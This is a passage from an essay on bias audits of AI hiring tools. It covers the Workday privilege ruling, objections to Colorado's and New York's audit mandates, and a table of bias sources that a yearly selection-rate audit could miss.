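One of the better arguments for mandatory audits is that companies can keep voluntary tests secret, as the Workday case shows. Workday tells customers that it tests its tools for bias. The plaintiffs asked for the results, but in May 2026 the court ruled that they were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. The court also took into account that Workday had not submitted the results to a regulator. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results can be privileged. Applicants can't commission their own tests because they don't have the software or the records, and many don't know that an employer uses AI.

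Critics of Colorado's first law said its duties would stifle innovation. Audits may be expensive for a small company, and they require sensitive personal data. If an audit reports only selection rates, an employer may adjust those rates without finding out whether the tool selects good workers. Passing an audit can also give false reassurance, as the pooled results at pymetrics would have done.

The evidence from New York shows that a mandate achieves little without enforcement, but it doesn't show that audits themselves are useless. The objection about false reassurance is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every employer complied. A yearly audit like New York's could miss most of the ways in which bias arises or changes:

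| Source of bias | What a yearly audit of selection rates could miss |
|---|---|
| A biased label | Whether the label misstates the outcome, because the audit doesn't check outcomes |
| Reuse for a new job or employer | A gap at one employer, if the auditor combines data from several |
| A change in the population | Any gap that opens after the audit, and changes in error rates at any time |
| A feedback loop | Slow growth, unless the auditor compares several years |
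| Training on model-written text | The cause of a gap, which looks the same as any other difference between versions |
| A correction that misfires | Harm to groups outside the audit, such as older or disabled people |
| A new prompt or model version | The effect of the change, until the next audit |

An employer that receives 1,000 applications a month could process 12,000 before the next audit revealed a new gap. More frequent audits would shorten this delay, but wouldn't help with a biased label or an unmeasured group. An audit after each material change would catch more of the problems caused by new versions, and employers could use Colorado's notices to decide when to run one. These audits would still miss changes in the applicants, because employers get no notice of those.
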